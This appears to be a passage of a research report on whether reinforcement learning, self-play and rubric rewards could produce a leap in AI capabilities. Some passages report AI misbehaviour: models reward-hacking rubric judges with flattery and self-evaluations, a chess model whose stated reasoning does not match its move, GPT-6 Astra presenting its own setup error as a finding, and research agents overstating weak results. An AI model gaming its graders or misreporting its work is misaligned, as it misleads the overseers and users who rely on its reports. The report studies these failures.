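AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. RL would have contributed indirectly if it made the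 models useful as researchers, but their research could improve any part of training, including pretraining. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the same data could instead reflect a jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by milder acceleration.

Labs could clear up much of this by publishing how they divide compute between pretraining and RL, but they have disclosed very little.

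| Developer | What it has disclosed about RL compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Zero's RL used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, by Khatri and colleagues' calculation |
| OpenAI | Relative amounts only: o3 used about ten times as much RL as o1 |
| xAI | A launch chart on which Grok 4's RL looks about equal to its pretraining |
| Anthropic | No split in METR's report; the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

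No leading lab appears to have published the split for a 2026 model. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. Even a published split would not replace a comparison of the same model before and after RL.

### Whether steady progress rules out a leap

An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if a model learns each one suddenly. Suppose a test has 30 problems, and the model's success rate on each goes from 10 to 90 percent over a ninefold increase in compute. If the hardest problem needs a million times more compute than the easiest, and the rest are evenly spaced between them on a logarithmic scale, the average score rises in a nearly straight line, by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The line on OpenAI's o1 chart rises by about 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so the chart is compatible with the model learning each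 problem suddenly.

Zheng and colleagues observed something like this in Craftax. Their agents first earned rewards by fighting enemies. Somewhere between $10^{14}$ and $3\times10^{14}$ calculations, they learned to enter a dungeon instead and largely stopped fighting. For a while, a smaller network outperformed a larger one because it could play more games with the same compute. None of this is visible in the long-run trend in the agents' ratings. A language model could likewise acquire an important research skill abruptly without changing METR's trend, though the trend is not evidence that it will.

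As with chess ratings, a steady rise can still amount to a leap if it is fast enough. If it doubled every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 22 months, which is fast enough for the middle version of the claim.

A steady rise is also hard to interpret because nobody has a proper unit of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. METR's measure, which is in hours, has the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes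 to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. On METR's original trend, the best models went from 3 minutes to 30 between about 2022 and 2024, mostly before labs began using RL heavily. The chart may therefore overstate progress in those years and understate how much it has sped up since.

A model that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily superhuman. METR's human times come from skilled people, not the world's best specialists. A model with a one-year horizon could complete half of the tasks that take such a person a year, faster and more cheaply, without using any strategy new to experts.

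## Can language models improve by playing against themselves or setting their own problems?

More compute helps only while a model has something suitable to practise on. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, but a fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as a language model improves. Researchers have therefore tried to give language models practice that does get harder, usually by having one copy of the model write problems for another.

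### One copy sets problems and another solves them

The copy that writes the problems is the *proposer*, and the copy that attempts them is the *solver*. The solver learns by ordinary RL with a checker, while the proposer is rewarded for problems of the right difficulty. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ and the average reward is the baseline, the weights in the update rule have a mean square of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, about 0.01 for one it gets right once in 100 attempts, and zero for one it always or never gets right.

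*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the programming language Python as the checker. Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, together with the input 1, 2, 3. Python runs it and returns 12. This gives three possible tasks for the solver: predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 12, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python can check the answers to all three, and for the second it accepts any input that produces 12. It also rejects programs that crash or that give different results when run twice. The proposer's reward for a problem was $1-p$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeded. A single program that returned its input unchanged was enough to start the loop.

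The average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on code. On tasks like those in training, a model with 3 billion weights levelled off after about 200 steps, while models with 7 and 14 billion were still improving, so the experiment doesn't show where they would have stopped.

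The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary RL on human-written problems. The loop also reduced variety, as Yue and colleagues found ordinary RL did. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the models' word choices became more predictable throughout training, though more slowly when the researchers stopped updating the proposer.

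### When the model also marks the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside checker as well. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The reward is highest when half of them agree.

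Training on the majority answer can reinforce mistakes. If the solver gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote and training makes it more common. According to *Questioning the Questions* (2026), R-Zero keeps only questions on which fairly close to half of the solver's answers agree. The solver can learn the most from these questions, but the vote on them is also the least reliable. A question that contradicts itself can look ideal by this measure because the solver's answers to it will vary widely.

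R-Zero nevertheless improved models at first. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran it on two Qwen base models. The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 41.9 to 48.2 for the model with 4 billion weights, and from 49.9 to 53.7 for the one with 8 billion. But *SPADE* (2026), which compares several self-play designs, notes that R-Zero's developers reported a plateau after a few rounds.

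Yu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on R-Zero, blame the plateau on drift and repetition. Without outside correction, the model reinforces its own mistakes, and because its knowledge is fixed, its questions become increasingly familiar. They gave the proposer a few human-written questions as examples and included human-written questions in the solver's training. With 5 percent of a collection of 232,000 questions, the larger model scored 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole collection. They say this approach delays the plateau.

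A penalty for repeated wording doesn't solve the problem either, since questions can look different and still exercise the same skill. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and compares questions by the skills they require, using code to represent them. This method may not work for subjects that are hard to put into code. In the worst case, training a model on its own consensus teaches it to ignore the question. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to always give the same stock answer, which earned a perfect reward because every attempt agreed.

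*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. This is true of facts, since a model cannot learn the melting point of an alloy it has never read about by questioning itself. But the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so in this sense AlphaZero's training added no information either. It used computation to turn the rules into skill. The same is possible in mathematics, where the axioms determine which proofs are valid, as long as something in the loop applies the rules correctly. Absolute Zero uses Python for this, but R-Zero has no equivalent.

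Some models don't plateau early. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, reports steady improvement through its fifth and final round, though five rounds is very few by AlphaZero's standards.

### What self-play guarantees in a game

Noam Brown's warning that self-play would behave strangely in mathematics rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $A_{ij}$ be the first player's average result when strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$, and let the players choose strategies with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Then

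$$\max_x \min_y\, x^{\top}\!A\,y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\, x^{\top}\!A\,y$$

The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest result the second player can hold the first to. If the players swap sides equally often, the value is zero, so there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. A player that can no longer find a way to beat a copy of itself has such a strategy, even if it has never met another opponent.

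Some forms of self-play don't find the optimal strategy. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by always countering its last version will keep cycling through the three moves, and there is no proof that a large neural network will converge in Go. But Go does have an optimal strategy, and finding it would give the developers the unbeatable player they want.

Problem-setting has no equivalent goal. If the proposer's gain were the solver's loss, the proposer would win by setting impossible problems. Designers therefore reward problems of medium difficulty, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the proposer asks whether a program that thoroughly scrambles its input will return an odd or an even number. The solver can only guess, so it is right half the time. A rule like R-Zero's then gives the proposer the maximum reward, although the solver has nothing to learn. Neither copy can do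 better by changing its behaviour, so the loop can stay there forever. Running the program in Python would grade every answer accurately, so even a perfect checker doesn't prevent this.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a simple negotiation game. Training then made the winner's moves more likely. After 400 training steps, the average score of a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights rose from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, although the games included no such problems. Training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average only to 39.7.

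The experiment supports the idea that a model needs an opponent that improves along with it. A model that trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores then stopped rising because it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the model won 50 to 52 percent of games against its own recent versions throughout training. Training was fragile, however. One side of a game often has an advantage, and unless the researchers kept a separate baseline for each side, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 steps and only stated its move.

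It's less clear that the model learned much from the games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its score by about ten points, to 43.4, but a game with three cards seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics. A model that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 1.4 points. Both results suggest that the games mainly got base models to use reasoning they had picked up in pretraining. Liu and colleagues chose 400 steps because progress had roughly converged by then, and there is little more to learn from games this small. Von Neumann's theorem applies only to the game itself, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement in algebra, which has to be tested by experiment.

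In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used separate AlphaZero-style networks to play games against themselves. They turned records of the networks' searches into written reasoning about the chosen move, the alternatives and the likely replies, then trained a language model on that text. The same 4-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, and its win rate in games it hadn't trained on rose from 15 to 45 percent. The method avoids fragile training, but the language model never generates its own practice, so the method works only where someone can first build a strong search program.

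### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is the closest anyone has come to applying AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It works in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is one step of a proof. Lean takes the place of the game's rules by either rejecting a step or returning the new list. A language model suggests steps, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores them. AlphaProof then trains the model on successful proofs so that it suggests better steps.

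AlphaProof started from the 100,000 human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention and generated 100 million of its own. This required a supply of statements to prove, so DeepMind had a Gemini model translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. Translation errors do less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that the system can practise proving or disproving.

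AlphaProof trains while it works on the hardest problems. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases, weaker versions and related statements, and trains on them. As it learns to prove the easier variants, it becomes able to prove harder ones, and may eventually prove the original. This progression serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's improving opponent, but the training is aimed at solving a single problem.

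At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaZero's approach therefore carried over to mathematics, but in 2024 it did not produce a program better than the best humans.

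### Keeping the problems useful

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that AlphaProof uses a fixed Gemini model to propose its variants, so the proposer can't learn bad habits. They tested whether a proposer could keep learning without picking up bad habits, and ran their experiment for much longer than earlier ones.

The experiment used 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and a DeepSeek proving model with 7 billion weights. In each round, the proposer is given a problem that the solver has never solved and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the original model, the *guide*, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a score for difficulty, so a hard problem earns little if the guide gives it a low score.

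The system was still solving new problems after 200 rounds. A curve fitted to its results, of the same kind that Khatri and colleagues used, levels off at 67.1 percent of the collection, about 7 percentage points above ordinary RL. After 8 million attempts, self-play had solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary RL never solved, and the number was still rising.

| Proposer | Result | What happened |
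|---|---|---|
| Sees an unsolved problem, and the guide scores its work | Levels off at 67.1 percent | Problems stayed short and relevant |
| Sees an unsolved problem, no guide | Levels off at 65.5 percent | Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length |
| Fixed, as in AlphaProof | Better than ordinary RL, worse than either version above | The solver soon mastered what the proposer could write |
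| Sees no unsolved problem, no guide | No better than ordinary RL | Problems were difficult but useless |

Without the guide, more than 80 percent of the problems eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". They were hard enough to earn the reward, but the solver learned almost nothing from them, much like the scrambled numbers in the example above. The guide made a fairly small difference, given that the fitted limits are uncertain by about 1.1 points, and showing the proposer a real problem mattered much more.

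The solver can also cause self-play to fail. When trained with a common RL method, its answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either always or never. That left no problems of medium difficulty, so the proposer had no reward to learn from. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler method that reinforces correct proofs only for problems the solver solves at most half the time.

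After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the collection than a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts per problem. The comparison favors the small model, which had made the equivalent of about 1,900 attempts per problem, some of them on practice problems. But ordinary RL also made many attempts per problem, and its progress stalled. This is probably the best evidence so far that self-play can lead a language model to solutions that more of the usual training would not reach. The self-play still relied on problems that people had written and that were well within human ability.

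### Difficulty without a proposer

A proposer that isn't trained can't learn to cheat, but its problems still have to get harder as the model improves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) introduces 400 small programs that each generate and check one type of problem, such as sorting a list, solving a sudoku or finding an integral. Each program has a difficulty setting with no upper limit. When the model gets at least 90 percent of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level, and it gradually drops the easiest levels.

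The starting model was the second ProRL model, which had already been trained with RL for more than 20,000 GPU-hours and had almost stopped improving. Training it on the 400 programs raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training used more than three times as much compute and raised the average by 0.49 points. Training on more types of problem also improved results on types that were not in the training.

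This partly answers Silver and Sutton's objection that a strong agent will outgrow any fixed generator. A model will never run out of longer lists to sort, but sorting 1,000 numbers instead of ten takes more care without requiring a new idea, and people have to invent each new type of problem. In Go, a stronger opponent provides new ideas as well as harder positions. The benchmark gains also don't show whether the model can now solve anything it couldn't have solved before with enough attempts.

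### Language models on chess

Chess is a good test of RL on language models because the rules are exact, a program can score any move, and self-play is known to lead from random moves to superhuman ability. If a model trained this way gets stuck in chess, the lack of a simulator or a reward can't be the reason.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The models saw the board and a list of legal moves, reasoned in writing and chose a move. In one version, only the best move earned a reward, and two of the three models learned nothing. In another, the reward for each move depended on a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. That worked better, but all the models levelled off after solving 25 to 30 percent of puzzles. Chess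 programs rated 1800, about the level of a good club player, solve 66.5 percent.

Fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not raise the plateau. Hwang and colleagues then tested what the models knew about chess. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever described the resulting board correctly. They did little better than chance at picking the better of two moves. The researchers concluded that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining, and that RL alone may not make up for it. Pretraining does supply plenty of mathematics for RL to build on.

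Later studies partly support this. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Reasoning Through Chess*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on about 120 million tokens of mostly chess data. RL then clearly improved its moves and reduced its false statements about the board, and the trained model beat OpenAI's much larger open model gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests. However, when a model had been fine-tuned to name the best move directly, it learned during RL to write reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. Fine-tuning on whole sequences of good moves avoided this.

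Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, point to a different cause. A model often proposes the same few moves in every attempt at a position, so it never finds the best one and has no alternatives to compare. Their method excludes the moves the model has already tried and asks again until it proposes the best one. They report better results on puzzles and in full games. Some of what looked like missing knowledge may therefore have been a failure to explore, which AlphaZero's search did automatically.

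The strongest result comes from a method that copies AlphaZero's loop more closely. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a system with about 4 billion weights. It picks three promising moves, analyses the position after each, and combines the results into a better explanation of the original position. The model then trains on that explanation so that it can evaluate positions better without analysing the moves ahead. Over seven rounds, its Lichess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one dip along the way. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer their developers' latest models, reached 2071 and 2201.

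QUEEN relied on other chess programs, though. It reads the board through the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero that is close to superhuman even without search. Without that network, an early version of QUEEN fell to a rating of 514, the same as a model that had lost all its games. Stockfish, another superhuman program, filtered out bad moves in every round. QUEEN also remained weaker than the Leela network inside it, and it learned by imitating improved explanations, not by RL. QUEEN shows that AlphaZero's cycle of searching and then learning from the search can work in words, at least with help from expert programs, but not that a language model can use it to surpass those programs.

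#### What the chess plateau shows

The plateau that Hwang and colleagues found shows that a perfect simulator and a reliable score aren't enough. AlphaZero started with less chess knowledge than any of these language models, but it also had search and a vast amount of practice.

The plateau is much weaker evidence of what language models could do with more training. The network that scored the moves had only 270 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest of the language models, yet it solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. So the language models were easily large enough to play well. But that network learned from 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish, while the language models trained on 19,200 positions, and AlphaZero played 44 million complete games. The commercial models' ratings of over 2000 also show that language models in general aren't limited to solving 25 to 30 percent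 of puzzles, although the developers haven't said how much chess those models trained on.

No lab appears to have published an experiment in which a leading language model trains by playing itself at chess on roughly AlphaZero's scale, with no help from a chess program. Superhuman play would be strong evidence that self-play works wherever the rules are exact. If the model got stuck well below that level, a shortage of simulators and rewards would no longer explain why language models haven't repeated AlphaZero's leap.

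## Do the gains reach work that no program can check?

The strong version of the forecast also covers work such as legal memos and research plans, which have no equivalent of a proof checker. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could improve that work through transfer, as Douglas and Schulman expect. Developers could also build rewards for the work directly, usually by having a second model grade it against written criteria.

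### Training on one subject and testing on another

The simplest way to look for transfer is to train a model with RL in one subject and test it in others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised scores in algebra by 21.8 percent and in a group of cognition tasks by 13.1 percent, even though the model remained poor at the games. The paper suggests that the games taught the general skill of working within constraints. But the model learned little about the games, so it may instead have learned to make better use of algebra it already knew, as seemed to happen when language models trained on three-card poker.

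*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports the second explanation. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers heavily, after RL in other subjects. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. Transfer also raised scores on easier mathematics sets considerably more than on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a difficult programming test. This weakens the case for a leap by transfer, which would have to show up on the hardest problems.

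Transfer can also do harm. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at programming. RL on code improved an instruction-tuned model's results in most other subjects, but a base model picked up the rigid format of the code data, which made it hard for graders to find its answers to other questions.

Transfer between subjects also depends on which one the model trains on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. For each pairing of training and test subject, it calculates a lower bound, a level that accuracy on new problems should exceed with high probability. Training on mathematics raised the bound for general reasoning by 25.9 points over the base model, the largest gain of any pairing. No other subject raised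 the bound for mathematics much, and training on database queries lowered it by about 4 points. If this holds for larger models, mathematics was a good subject for the labs to start with.

Some of the gains in other subjects probably come from habits the model learned in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that practised mathematics with a code tool. It then also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy, where it used the tool in much the same way. Knowing when to run a calculation is useful in many subjects, and a model can learn it without learning any biology.

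So training on one kind of question can improve a model's answers to another kind, although Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer outside mathematics. But the test questions in all these experiments, even the philosophy ones, have reference answers, so the results don't show whether a model trained on mathematics writes a better legal opinion.

### Rewards from written criteria

The second route is the marking by criteria that Douglas described. Researchers call the criteria for a question a *rubric*, and a judge model applies them. In a typical version, the reward is

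$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the number of points for that criterion. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for asking about breathlessness and 2 for plain language. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about breathlessness earns 0.7.

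This makes RL possible in medicine, law or finance, but it also brings the judge's biases into the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score for an answer as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality. Noise averages out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, so training can push $B$ steadily upwards. Earlier researchers had already seen this happen. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found models adding long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the judge.

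How long a rubric stays useful depends on what still varies between a model's answers. Suppose the answers differ in quality with standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and in their appeal to the judge's biases with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, that both follow independent bell curves, and that there is no noise. When the judge prefers one answer to another, the share of the difference in score that reflects real quality is on average

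$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

Early in training, the standard deviation of quality might be three times that of appeal, so 90 percent of the difference in the judge's scores reflects quality. Later, when nearly all the answers meet the obvious criteria, the standard deviation of quality might be only half that of appeal. Then only 20 percent of the difference reflects quality, and training mostly teaches the model to please the judge. This happens even though the judge is as good as before, because the model has already learned most of what it could from the rubric.

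Whether the early stage counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* counts any upward drift in the average bias as hacking, so a model could be hacking the reward while its answers are still improving. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an older, stricter definition that requires a higher score to come with worse results. The stricter definition matters more for the forecast, because a developer can accept some flattery as long as the medical advice improves.

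The clearest experiment is in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on medical and scientific rubrics. Throughout training, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge both graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The models' scores from the first judge rose, but their scores from the stronger judge did not.

The paper's remedy is to hide a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the criteria keep changing. Hiding 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. It raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 percent on hard medical questions and up to 7 percent on research questions, and narrowed the gap between the judges. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, so developers could use both methods. The gains from hiding criteria are useful but fairly small, and were measured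 in small models. The stronger judge is also a language model and may share some of the weaker one's blind spots.

For some work, even experts don't agree on a clear standard. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that experienced researchers choose the proposal that the benchmark labels as better 77 percent of the time, even after the developers took steps to increase agreement. That disagreement would limit how much a model could improve from a reward based on such preferences.

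### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored part of research taste, a skill that seems impossible for a program to check. It tested how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them once somebody else has chosen the problem. The eight tasks came from AI development and included selecting pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. Each run ended when the experiments had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

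Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Models are improving faster at matching experts than at surpassing them. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

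The models' submissions also showed little novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 of them by how far they departed from published methods. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent any components either: 20 percent of their submissions followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent modified a published component. Combining known methods may be the sensible choice with 40 hours of chip time.

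Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked leading models to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could measure their progress, so the lack of a score can't explain the failure. This suggests that the difficulty of inventing something is partly separate from the difficulty of checking it.

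### Doing a whole job

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the output against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

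The models did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, when most researchers would at least have wondered whether they had set up the experiment badly.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

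A model can average 82 percent and still pass no tasks, because a pass requires meeting every criterion. If a task has ten independent criteria and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time. At 98 percent per criterion, it would meet all ten 82 percent of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve a lot without passing anything and then begin to pass quite suddenly.

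Research papers are an even harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

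The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial hypotheses were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

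The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human authors had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing. It also covers only two papers. Still, the scores weren't close to acceptance, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working never recommended acceptance either. Those reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

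That last detail is mildly encouraging for rubric rewards because it suggests that models can recognise a weak paper before they can write a strong one.

### Forecasting

A program can score a forecast of a public event exactly by comparing it with what happened, so no judge model is necessary. The score is a good example of what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, but nobody can know it in advance, and it may take months to arrive.

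The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, called bots, and professional forecasters. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions and finished only slightly ahead of the ten best bots. In the summer round, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

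These contests can't detect small differences because luck affects the results so much. Suppose an event has a 75 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 75 percent while another says 70. If they are scored by squared error, the better forecaster needs about 1,200 such questions to build a lead twice the size of the typical random error.

The same noise makes forecasting a slow way to train a model. Developers can save time by training on old questions, as long as they remove everything written after the event. Otherwise the model can learn to look up the answer instead of predicting it.

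### Why these results are compatible

| Test | Task for the AI | Feedback during the work | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments for a set problem | Fast and exact | Best expert attempt on each task | AI 2.3 times as efficient |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Give probabilities for future events | None until the event | Ten professionals | Statistical tie |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Do complete pieces of staff work | No automatic score | Epoch's standard for employees | No model passed any task |
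| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Reviews by other AI models | Standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

Models do well where the question is clear and one number sums up the result, even if that number arrives late, but they do badly where they have to decide what a good result would be. Forecasting is like TasteVal in this respect, although the future seems much harder to check than a chart. A forecaster never has to decide which question is worth answering or when the work is good enough to hand over.

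The human standards also differ. TasteVal's experts had limited time on an unfamiliar problem, conditions that favour a system trained on a vast range of text and cheap to run. Epoch's staff know what their readers expect and what the organisation has published before. An efficient experimenter could easily fall short of their standard by producing a cluttered chart.

### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with checkable results from its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only checkable tasks. Their main evidence is the pair of rejected papers, which came from a study all three worked on. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

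The rejected papers, Epoch's results and the failure to match a human invention are all evidence that a gap exists. Determining whether it is growing requires measuring performance on both kinds of task at two or more dates, but Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single period.

TasteVal contains one small comparison over time. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores, so the model had to infer what counted as progress.

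| Efficiency compared with the human experts | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut each model's efficiency roughly in half. From the older model to the newer one, efficiency rose eightfold with the score visible and more than ninefold with it hidden, so the gap did not grow in proportional terms. The absolute difference grew from about 0.08 to 0.58, which someone could read as evidence of a widening gap. With only four tasks, the drop from hiding the score isn't statistically significant. The hidden-score figures also understate the models' performance, because the experts they are compared with could see their scores.

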